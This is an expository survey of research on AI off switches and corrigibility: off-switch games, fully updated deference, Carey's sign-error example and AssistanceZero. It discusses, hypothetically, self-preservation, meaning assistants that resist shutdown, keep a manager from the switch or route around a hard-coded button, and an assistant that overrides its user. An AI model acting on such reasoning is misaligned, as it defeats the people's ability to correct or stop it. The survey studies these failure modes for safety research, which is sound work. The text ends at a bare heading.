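The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant about the action. A real assistant will often know more than the human about some part of it, and a very capable one may know far more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared reward, the rational human, the single round and the assumption that there is no penalty for waiting, but gives each player some private information.

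Their main example is the File Deletion game. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. She knows which, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained a piece of code to do the job and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. She can't see that. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

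| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code and has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The pair gets 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

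They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant waits, she knows the code must be modern, so she allows it on version 2.0, for +5, and stops it on version 1.0. The overall average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses her half of the time, even though it shares her reward exactly and has no doubt about her judgement.

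The assistant waits partly because waiting gives the human information. The players can't talk, so the assistant can signal that the code is modern only by waiting in that case and not in the other. If it could describe the code, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and it could always leave the decision to her. If instead she told the assistant which version she had, it could make every decision itself. A clarifying question can therefore replace deference, since an assistant that has asked her for everything relevant gains nothing by letting her decide.

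Garber and colleagues prove in general that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, the pair loses nothing by letting that player decide. In the original off-switch game, that player is the human.

One might expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of code:

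| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. Her best choice is to allow everything on version 2.0 and stop everything on the others, and the assistant's best reply is always to wait for her decision. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the full number, she can pick out version 1.0, the only system on which code B does serious harm. The assistant should then run code A at once and leave only code B to her, so it consults her less even though she knows more. She should stop code B only on version 1.0. The pair then runs the code in every case except the one worth −5, for an average of 8/6 = 4/3. If the assistant still waited every time, the average would be at most 7/6.

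Taking information away from the assistant can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, and sometimes introduces new ones. She is either a novice or an expert, and the fix is worth:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can count the bugs fixes them without asking when there are many, because that helps everyone. Otherwise it waits, and the novice allows the fix while the expert stops it. The average payoff is 11/6. Now suppose the assistant can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few. If it waited whenever there were more than a few, the expert couldn't tell a helpful fix from a harmful one. The assistant does better to go ahead in all those cases, accepting a payoff of −1 when an expert has more than a few bugs but not many,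 for an average of 10/6. With less information, it waits less often, only when there are few bugs.

More information can make the assistant defer more or less often. The human and the assistant try to take the action in good cases and avoid it in bad ones, but their information limits which cases they can tell apart. When either player learns something, a better division of the cases may become possible, and it may require more waiting or less. The reward from the best pair of policies never falls as information increases. Allowing more messages can also raise or lower deference. In one family of games, the assistant always waits if it can say nothing, hardly ever waits if it can choose between two messages, and always waits again if it can choose among three, which is enough to describe everything it sees.

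Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, could still reduce deference when the human never considers why the assistant has consulted her. Giving such a human more information could even lower the shared reward.

The assistant bypasses the human only when doing so gives her more reward, but Garber and colleagues point out that the reward in the model may not capture everything she cares about, such as staying in control. They leave open how often games like their examples arise in practice. A manager who finds that the assistant has run some code without asking can't tell from that alone whether it knew something she didn't or had misjudged what she wanted.

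### What it takes to respect a shutdown order

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked which conditions would be enough for an assistant to shut down when it should. Their running example is a chatbot that can influence whether the user tells it to stop, and can then decide whether to comply. They separate two properties. A system is shutdown aligned if it always shuts down when, given what the human knows, she would be better off without it. It is shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

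- It obeys, so it shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- It keeps her vigilant, which means that she asks for shutdown whenever she should. It can't hide what it is doing or deceive her about it.
- It is cautious, so that switching it off does no harm on average. This prevents it from making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant playing an assistance game is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

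1. By the time it decides whether to shut down, it knows what the human wants.
2. Its decision settles the matter. It has not, for instance, started copies of itself that would carry on.
3. The human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed.
4. The assistant knows everything that she has observed.

The File Deletion game fails the last condition because the assistant doesn't know which version the human is running. The third condition fails when a manager sometimes says "stop" by mistake.

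Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that the assistant does what she says. Under the first condition it already knows whether it should stop, so it would stop without being told. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user tells it. It is shutdown aligned because it always shuts down when it should, but the user doesn't control it. If the user came to want obedience above all, this chatbot would do worse than one that was switched off.

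Carey and Everitt need further conditions to guarantee that a shutdown-aligned assistant also follows orders. The assistant must not shut down in every case, its decision must again settle the matter, and it must be cautious. It must also consider it possible that shutting down is right whenever the human asks for shutdown or fails to ask when she should. Under these conditions, the assistant has to keep her vigilant and follow every shutdown order she gives. The guarantee doesn't cover orders that she would never give in the situations the assistant expects, such as orders she might give after an unforeseen change of mind.

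Carey and Everitt say that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances, and that assistance-game agents can often fail to be instructable. For example, an assistant that starts from a wrong prior or reward model may ignore a shutdown order. Carey examined this weakness in earlier work, which MIRI announced in *New paper*.

A more direct method is to let the system pursue any objective, but only through policies that satisfy all three requirements. This guarantees instructability whenever such a policy exists. But two of the requirements, vigilance and caution, are defined by what is good for the human, so a designer who wanted to impose them exactly would need the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could build a machine to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch.

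## What happens when the assistant has learned all it can

An assistant in an assistance game defers to the manager because she knows what she wants and it doesn't. The game also gives it a reason to learn what she wants, since it works better the more it knows about her. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this defeats the purpose, because an assistant that defers only out of ignorance will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, and may stop much sooner if it can predict this. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, sets out the argument, which has become the usual objection to assistance games.

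### The argument step by step

The argument begins where the off-switch game does and then follows the assistant further:

1. The assistant doesn't know which of several targets is the right one. It believes that the human knows, and that her behaviour depends on the answer.
2. If she reaches for the off switch, the assistant concludes that it was probably pursuing the wrong target. It lets her press the switch, because she will serve the right target better than its own best guess would.
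3. If her behaviour depends on the target, the assistant can also work out the target by observing her.
4. Once it has done that, she knows nothing about the target that it doesn't, so it gains nothing by deferring.
5. The assistant's best plan is therefore to stay on, learn the target and then pursue it.

Yudkowsky grants the first two steps for the sake of argument. His objection is that the other three follow from them.

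His example has three possible targets, each with a probability of one third, and no outcome that is good for all of them. Suppose the assistant on the shared drive thinks the manager wants her files sorted by client, by project or by date. The right order is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth 0. The assistant starts sorting by client, and she reaches for the switch. It now gives project and date a 50% probability each. If she switches it off, it expects her to finish the job by hand in the order she prefers, which is worth 70 because she is slower.

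Suppose also that the assistant has missed her real reason for reaching for the switch. A court has ordered the firm to leave the drive unchanged, so any sorting is worth −100 to her.

| What the assistant does | What it expects | What she gets if nothing should move |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on sorting by client | 0 | −100 |
| Picks project or date and sorts that way | 50 | −100 |
| Sorts half the files each way | 50 | −100 |
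| Lets her switch it off | 70 | 0 |
| Keeps her from the switch, finds out which order she prefers, then sorts | 100, less the cost of finding out | −100 |

Without the last option, the assistant would let her switch it off, since 70 is more than 50. It doesn't need to think she is better at filing than it is. If it had ten theories left instead of two, a guess would be worth only 10, and she would have to do only slightly better than that for the assistant to defer. Yudkowsky mentions one exception, where a compromise suits every theory. If the only possibilities were that people want paperclips or that they want staples, filling the universe with half of each would probably beat anything people would do for themselves.

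The last option changes the result, because the assistant prefers it to letting the manager switch it off whenever finding out reduces the value of the outcome by less than 30. The figure of 70 may be too low, because the manager might restart a corrected version of the assistant instead of doing the work by hand. If that were worth 95, the assistant would resist only if finding out reduced the value by less than 5, which a very capable assistant could probably manage.

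Scott Alexander retells the argument as a short comic scene in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). An AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People try to shut it down, pointing out that if it lets them, they will fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They truthfully answer red, which removes its only reason to let them stop it, so it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

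### Why the assistant might resist before it has learned anything

Yudkowsky argues that a capable assistant would act on step 5 immediately. If people can predict that it will want to run things without them after seeing all the evidence, the assistant can predict this too. It will then resist being switched off now to protect what it will do later. He concludes that it would be no easier to shut down than an AI with a fixed objective.

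This applies to the off switch but not to everything the assistant does. An assistant that expects to learn whether the manager prefers project or date doesn't know yet, so it has good reason to keep copies, make only reversible changes, and ask her. It could therefore seem careful and attentive for a long time and resist only when someone tried to switch it off.

### Ways to keep the assistant unsure

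Yudkowsky finds that trying to keep an assistant deferring by making it believe it can never learn the target conflicts with the conditions for deferring. The assistant defers because it thinks the manager will act differently depending on the target, and if she does, watching her reveals it. If she would act the same way whatever the target was, her actions would have to suit all the remaining theories fairly well, and the assistant could probably find something that suits them even better without her. If its doubt had no connection to her at all, it would act on the average of its theories, as shown earlier.

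The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that an assistant is careful because of how much it still expects to learn, which can be small even when its doubt is large. The post measures this by how far the assistant expects its beliefs to move. A truthful answer gives about 0.72 bits of information on average to an assistant that is 80% sure the manager wants a folder deleted, and about 0.08 bits to one that is 99% sure. An assistant with two equally likely theories has only one bit to learn in total, so the amount it expects to learn from each new exchange must eventually shrink towards zero.

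In 2021, Daniel Filan raised this objection with Hadfield-Menell, asking what happens once the assistant has learned everything human behaviour can teach it. By Filan's account, Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if people's preferences change. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that the manager changes her mind about old project folders. An assistant that was certain last week that she wanted them deleted is only 98% sure this week. If deleting a folder is worth +10 when she wants it gone and −30 when she doesn't, asking is worth 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. It will be worth at least that much every week, so an assistant that accounts for changing preferences always has a reason to ask.

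But the designer has to choose the 2%, and if it is too low, the assistant will dismiss real changes of mind as slips. The assistant also expects her to move only between preferences it can represent, so it will keep asking whether she still wants the folders deleted but never consider that a court might have told her to keep them.

Hadfield-Menell also pointed out that finding out what they want takes people time and effort and can be unpleasant, so even the best pair of policies would not identify everything. The assistant is left with some doubt but no reason to defer, because asking the remaining questions would take more effort than the answers are worth. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his reply to Russell on Astral Codex Ten. An assistant stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain.

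### If the assistant has learned the right target

In the simplest case, the assistant learns what the manager wants. She then loses nothing when it stops deferring, because it will do what she would have told it to. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if the designers had set up the learning correctly and the learning had really removed the uncertainty, "you do actually not need an off switch". A comment below "utility uncertainty vs expected information gain" calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible". Alexander calls it a sovereign, and says that nobody realistically expects to get one on the first try, or even the thousandth.

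One defender of Russell's approach argues that fully updated deference is weak evidence against the approach. The assistant resists shutdown because it believes that shutdown would be bad for the human. If it is right, she is better off. If it is wrong, the error came from something other than updating, such as a prior that excluded what she really wants. That is a serious problem, but it would be a problem for almost any method of building AI. The same defender worries more that commercial developers may select systems for how effectively they act and neglect whether their beliefs are accurate, because accuracy is expensive.

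Russell also replies using the off-switch game, treating "do nothing and keep observing" as the action the assistant is considering. By the theorem, the assistant should propose this action and let the human decide, unless it is already certain what she will say. If staying on could do harm, for instance because the assistant is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, she can stop it. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem.

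In the filing example, a manager who wanted her files sorted by project, and who knew that the assistant would soon find this out, would have no reason to switch it off, since she would get nearly 100 instead of 70. So if the assistant believes that she is rational and well informed, it should conclude from her reaching for the switch that something is wrong with all its theories. It can carry on only by deciding that she has made a mistake. Russell's reply works if the truth is among the theories the assistant can consider and the assistant is right about how reliable she is. Yudkowsky's objection works if she has a reason that the assistant can't represent, because the assistant can then explain her action only as a mistake.

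A manager whose assistant keeps her away from the off switch can't tell whether it understands her perfectly or has misunderstood her from the start. She needs the switch most when she can't tell, as Yudkowsky also says. If designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to what people want, he would consider the problem of aligning a superintelligence reduced to building a system with that prior.

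### Carey's sign error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left programming errors in the assistant's reward function to future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked through an example with such an error to see whether the assistant would still have an incentive to defer.

In his game, a human recommends an action and the assistant decides what to do. A safe job is worth 1, and a risky job is worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky job is therefore worth 2 or −50. The assistant treats the human as nearly perfect, with less than a 1% chance of choosing at random.

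In 90% of systems, the programmers have written the reward function correctly. In the other 10%, they have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the assistant believes the risky job is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty assistant takes the risky job whatever the human recommends, even if its beliefs about θ are sensible.

The harm occurs when the reward function is faulty and θ is 1, which happens in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases. A 5% chance of losing 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The gain in the remaining cases is at most 2, so the game's average payoff is negative. If the human always recommends the better job, it is about −1.05.

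Adding a shutdown button after the assistant has chosen the risky job doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it. The faulty assistant compares shutting down, worth 0, with the job, which it believes is worth at least 2, and carries on.

Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the shutdown, so the assistant must stop when the human tells it to. The human can now recommend the safe job first and order a shutdown if the assistant ignores her. A working assistant takes the safe job and earns a reward of 1. A faulty one takes the risky job, and she shuts it down, so the reward is 0. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

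This works only as long as the assistant can't get around the button. If there is another route to the risky job on which the button doesn't work, the faulty assistant takes it, because it thinks there is a small chance that the human will order a shutdown by mistake. That brings back the 5% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 2.5.

Carey tried changing the reward for shutting down in order to remove the incentive to take the other route. One version pays a large bonus for shutting down. Another, called utility indifference, pays the assistant exactly what it would have expected to earn by carrying on. The results of all the versions are as follows:

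| Set-up | What a faulty assistant does when θ is 1 and she orders a shutdown | Can the human expect to come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant decides whether to obey the button | Ignores her | No |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Stops | Yes, with 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a way round it | Goes round it | No |
| The same, with a large bonus for stopping | Stops, but so does a working assistant | No, she gets 0 |
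| The same, with indifference, if the way round has a small cost | Stops | Yes, with 0.9 |
| The same, with indifference, if the way round brings a small gain | Goes round it | No |

Carey thinks the small gain in the last row is as realistic as the small loss, because an assistant might find another use for the button's hardware. He leaves open how to make indifference work reliably.

If fewer than about 6% of systems had the sign error, the human would come out ahead on average without any button, though she would still sometimes lose 50. Carey claims only that the loss can occur. This requires no unusual assumptions about the assistant's reasoning, which is flawless apart from one wrong symbol.

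The example also depends on the assistant giving the error zero probability, because even a very small doubt about the right thing can restore its obedience. Suppose a faulty assistant were 99% sure of its reward function but allowed a 1% chance that the sign was wrong, and suppose it expected the human to recommend the wrong job one time in 200. If she recommended the safe job, the assistant would raise its probability that the sign was wrong from 1% to about 67%. It would then estimate the risky job's value at about −11 and take the safe one.

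Carey would answer that the designer has to foresee what the assistant should be uncertain about. He writes that the off-switch theorem would protect people in practice only if the assistant were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. No program can reason over every possible world and set of values, so programmers will use approximations, and every approximation would need to be free of bugs and suited to circumstances that nobody has yet met.

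His second example challenges the check that Milli and colleagues proposed for missing features, in which the assistant obeys its first few orders regardless and keeps obeying if it can't predict them. Suppose a bug makes the assistant treat archiving a folder and deleting it as the same action, which it always carries out by deleting. Each time the manager archives something, the assistant sees the action it predicted. Its predictions seem perfect, so it passes the check and goes on deleting her files indefinitely. If the bug instead made it confuse shutting down with another action, it could ignore her shutdown orders permanently.

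Carey concludes that people need a shutdown mechanism for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. He proposes a small, simple module, ideally one that engineers could prove correct. Even when other parts of the design are wrong, the rest of the system should let the module override it, have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game.

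This is sound advice for designing a shutdown mechanism, but the module can't be entirely independent of the rest of the system, because the assistant's incentive to bypass it depends on the reward function, which is one of the parts that might be wrong. His own table of failures shows how little it takes to create that incentive. The module also can't protect people from an assistant that behaves well until it finds a way around it.

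In the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Adam Gleave calls this a real problem but adds that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. He also says that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never claimed to have solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. He connects Carey's example with Yudkowsky's argument. An assistant that has learned your preferences perfectly may be fine without deference, but one wrongly convinced that you love vanilla ice cream will not listen when you ask for chocolate. It may decide you are too embarrassed to admit to such a plain taste.

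### Whether the assistant could discover its mistake

Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky alongside his own account, and concluded that they disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody could correct. He thought Russell's argument made sense if this couldn't happen and Yudkowsky's made sense if it could.

Russell thinks that only a badly chosen prior could produce such a model. His assistant starts with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and gradually converges on the truth. Until then it will "choose cautious actions, ask permission, observe more". To become completely certain of something terrible, such as that people want a universe of paperclips in one of three colours, it would have to start with zero probability on every other possibility. He sees that as the old problem of a fixed objective, which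 has little to do with off switches.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a wide prior is enough. He thinks any rule for learning from people that anyone now knows how to state would settle on something far from what they value, and that maximising it would destroy everything they care about. He gives no proof of this and relies mostly on the failure of earlier proposals. According to the Arbital entry, critics had immediately refuted every formal proposal made as of 2017.

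A better reason to expect trouble comes from Russell's side. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that observation alone can't always show what a person wants. Brain activity that reliably predicts what someone does next could be the pleasant expectation of ice cream, or it could trigger a tic he would love to be rid of. More data will improve the prediction without showing which it is. To tell them apart, the assistant needs some assumption about which behaviour reflects what people want. Alexander makes a similar point. He had rewritten his article several times, frowning and cursing at the keyboard, and an assistant could conclude that he enjoyed spending his day this way.

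A wide prior protects the assistant against a wrong belief about the manager's wishes but not against a wrong rule for interpreting her. Suppose it assumes that she keeps every draft because she values them, when in fact she never gets round to deleting them. Each new draft she saves will make it surer of its mistake. It could ask whether she values them, but it would also use its rule to interpret her answer. If it thought people were too modest to admit how much they valued their drafts, it could explain away a plain "no".

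Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this kind of error, because it only compares the theories that the assistant already has. Suppose an assistant is certain that the manager wants a folder deleted and believes that she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. She says "no" ten times in a row. On the assistant's theory, the chance of this is one in ten billion, which would lead a statistician to reject the theory. But the assistant has no other theory to compare it with, so it remains certain.

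Some defenders of Russell's approach think that if a good assistant saw something that all its theories made wildly improbable, it would suspect that the right theory was missing and look for new ones that fit both the old and new evidence. Building an assistant this way is sensible, and it answers the argument that an assistant must eventually run out of doubt. However, it goes beyond the model in which the theorems hold, where the list of possible preferences is fixed from the start. It also requires the assistant to see the person's behaviour correctly, and Carey's second example shows that it may not.

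Yudkowsky thinks the assistant would have to believe that its own reasoning about the target will reach the wrong answer even after it has allowed for that belief, and that letting people shut it down is the only exception. This is difficult because a system that notices evidence against its reasoning normally corrects the reasoning and trusts the result. He compares the problem to the decision theory puzzle Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Whatever the man decides, his decision is evidence that he should have chosen the other city. Yudkowsky suggests the puzzle as a direction for research, but says it isn't clear that any theory of how to solve it would help.

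### How close is close enough

Russell also argues that the assistant doesn't need to be exactly right. Suppose its prior excludes the manager's true preferences but includes others that are only 0.1% different, meaning that an assistant maximising them would give her at least 99.9% of what she could have had. She would probably still be far better off than if she did the work herself. Alexander disagrees and says the argument against deference applies even if the assistant's preferences are 0.1% different from hers.

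They can both be right because they measure different things. Russell defines a small difference by its results, so a small difference has good results by definition. Suppose we instead count how many preferences the assistant has right. An assistant deletes 1,000 folders and is right about 999 of them, each worth 1 unit to delete. The last holds the firm's tax records, and deleting it loses the firm 3,000 units. The assistant is right about 99.9% of the folders and still does a net 2,001 units of harm. Milli and colleagues found the same kind of failure when the assistant's model left out a feature that mattered to the person.

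An assistant with the wrong target might still have no reason to fight people, and Yudkowsky lists several such cases. The best outcome for it might also be the best for people, its task might be so limited that nothing else concerns it, or it might expect to lose more than it gained by fighting. An assistant that tidies one drive and has no interest in anything else fits the second case better than one that runs a whole company. A comment below "utility uncertainty vs expected information gain" makes a similar point about household work, where a robot that never finds the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

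### Whether uncertainty only restates the problem

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argues more broadly that designing a rule that will lead an AI to a good goal is the same problem as specifying a good goal, and that talk of uncertainty distracts from it. He had included the 2016 paper in a course on alignment and later said that was probably a mistake.

Russell answered a version of this charge in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, nobody would say that writing a correct program to calculate it only moves the problem somewhere else. Yudkowsky agreed that looking for a rule for learning what people want is progress, because such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what they want. But he thinks this is progress towards an AI that doesn't need correcting, and that it doesn't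 help people stop an AI whose rule was wrong, because that AI would also resist any attempt to edit the rule.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a similar difficulty. In principle, a human could play an assistance game by typing out her reward function and leaving the rest to the assistant. She could convey almost anything this way, but only if she and the assistant used the same code. If they didn't, the assistant could behave arbitrarily badly, and in some codes a small mismatch would make it minimise what she wanted. He said this turns the problem of specifying preferences into the problem of specifying how to specify them.

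Ngo's criticism is fair for an assistant that has finished learning, because its behaviour then depends entirely on the rule and on what it concluded from the evidence using that rule. The criticism is less fair while the assistant is still learning, because it then asks useful questions and avoids changes that it can't undo, and an AI with a fixed objective does neither. How much this helps depends on how long the learning lasts and whether people use the time to find errors in the rule. Some researchers hope that better models of human behaviour will keep pace with more capable machines, so that each generation of assistants has a rule good enough for its abilities.

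Another reply in the same debate describes two sources of corrigibility. In assistance games it is a by-product, because the assistant accepts correction only while it has something to learn. It could also come from people's preferences, if the assistant learned that they want to be able to stop it and treated that as part of its objective. Suppose the manager places a value of 40 on being able to switch the assistant off. Keeping her from the switch is then worth at most 100 − 40 = 60, less than the 70 from letting her press it, however much the assistant has learned about her filing.

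The researcher who drew this contrast thinks an assistant could plausibly learn to be corrigible well enough that fully updated deference wouldn't be a big problem. Even then, he isn't convinced that uncertainty about the reward deals with the major difficulties. This kind of corrigibility is also only as reliable as the process by which the assistant learned the preference. If it learned that she valued the switch at 20 instead of 40, it would expect 80 from keeping her away from the switch, minus what it lost in finding out what she wanted. It would have no doubt left, so her objections wouldn't change its mind.

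## Training assistants by assistance games

Most chatbots learned what people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or some variant of it. Like an assistance game, RLHF treats people's reactions as evidence of what they want, but developers finish collecting that evidence before the assistant meets its users. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Developers train a neural network to predict text from a very large collection, and then to imitate good responses that people have written.
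2. People compare pairs of responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If people choose A 73% of the time, A's score should be 1 higher than B's.
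4. Developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

Suppose 70% of raters and customers take "clean up the shared drive" to mean sorting the files, and 30% take it to mean deleting some. Sorting gets the higher score, so an assistant that maximises the score always sorts, and 30% of customers get the wrong job. In an assistance game, each customer has her own θ, which the assistant cannot observe during use. If the right job is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 1 minus any penalty for asking, so the assistant should ask unless that penalty is above 0.3. An RLHF assistant may ask too, but only if raters gave questions high scores, which depends on how developers collect the ratings.

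Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues add in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that RLHF rewards an assistant for whatever raters approve of, including wrong answers that look right. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person it works for.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than one that learns a reward first and then acts on it. Part of the advantage comes from mixing learning with acting. An assistant that doesn't know whether the manager wants tidier files or more free space can start by merging duplicate files, which helps either way, and ask her about the old project folders only if the answer turns out to matter. A system that finishes learning before it starts work must settle every question in advance, including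 many that will never come up.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny settings, such as the cooking game with six recipes. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in the block-building computer game Minecraft. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. They build a house whose blueprint only the human can see. The pair gains one point for each block that either player correctly places or removes, and loses one for each mistake.

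The blueprint is θ, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. No program could list them all, but the reward adds up block by block, so the assistant needs only the probability of each type of block at each position, a total of 11,000 numbers.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that adjusts a network towards actions that tend to precede high rewards. PPO learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it hardly helped when it couldn't. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version, which built 7% of the house, got extra reward for placing correct blocks and no reward for the human's work. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that removing the reward for the human's work could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from placing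 any blocks.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero predicts them:

1. A neural network reads the history of what both players have done and proposes actions for the assistant.
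2. The same network predicts what the human would do next, and the program picks one of those actions at random, according to their probabilities.
3. The program works out the resulting state of the building and estimates the reward by averaging over the network's current beliefs about the blueprint.
4. The program repeats this many times, looking further ahead, and favours the action that the search has tried most often.
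5. Training then adjusts the network so that it proposes what the search chose and makes better predictions.

The beliefs in step 3 take account of the human's simulated moves, so the search can find that an action will be worth more after she has revealed something. With a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training, the assistant did as follows:

| | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
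|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 71% | 200 | None |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| With AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The simulated human had to behave like real people for the assistant to learn to help them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. Models that only maximise reward, including one close to the noisily rational human of the earlier theory, predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. After ten minutes they had finished at least 99% of a house, while real people had finished 80%. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it had finished 41%. The best compromise was a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what the imitation model would do. It had finished 75%. Assistants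 trained with the purely reward-maximising models did worst, which suggests that the rational human assumed in the off-switch theorem would be a poor model for training assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that imitate ordinary methods. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from the first and also learned to copy an expert human assistant, as chatbots do before RLHF. Sixteen people then built the same house repeatedly, with different assistants in random order and without knowing which was which, and rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

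| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by a simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | None | |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2% | Not tested |
| Copies an expert assistant | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

The participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were most impressed by how it took corrections. In one case it had built the walls a block too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. It had learned, rather than been programmed, to treat a broken block as evidence about the whole wall.

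The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can be trained at a scale that once seemed infeasible. It is less informative about whether they outperform RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not test because a single movement in Minecraft is hard to judge on its own. The assistant trained to imitate an expert had only nine sessions to learn from. Neither player could speak or switch the other off, so the study tested learning from corrections, not asking or deference.

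For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as the players' actions. Developers would write a large set of task descriptions. A second language model would play a user with one of those tasks in mind, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have reason to ask about anything the user had left out. Because the set of tasks would serve as its prior, the assistant would also inherit the gaps in that set, along with any mistakes the judge tended to make.

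### What can be guaranteed

There is no proof that AssistanceZero gets close to the best possible result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do prove such a guarantee for a version of the game that repeats over many rounds. They measure success by assistance regret, which is α times the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the players actually earned. If α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and the best pair would have earned 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, players who earned 4,500 would have a regret of about 5,057 − 4,500 = 557.

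For this α, they give learning procedures whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how to translate sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows only like √T, and halving the shortfall takes 4 times as many rounds. No procedure can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

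The main difficulty is the number of possible policies. With ten values of θ and three actions for each player, there are 3¹⁰ × 3³, or about 1.6 million, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a list that matches each human action with a response. Adding a match never hurts, because the human can ignore it, but each addition helps less as the list grows. Problems with such diminishing returns can be solved approximately with efficient algorithms, and the usual limit on the quality of the approximation is 1 − 1/e, the ceiling mentioned earlier for this game.

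The human and the assistant also have to learn at the same time without confusing each other. In the solution, the human rarely changes how she signals, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. So the human has to follow a prescribed procedure too, which an office manager won't do. The guarantee also requires that the assistant's actions don't change the human's preferences. It doesn't cover a manager who starts to care about file names after seeing the assistant's first attempt.

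### Goals in words

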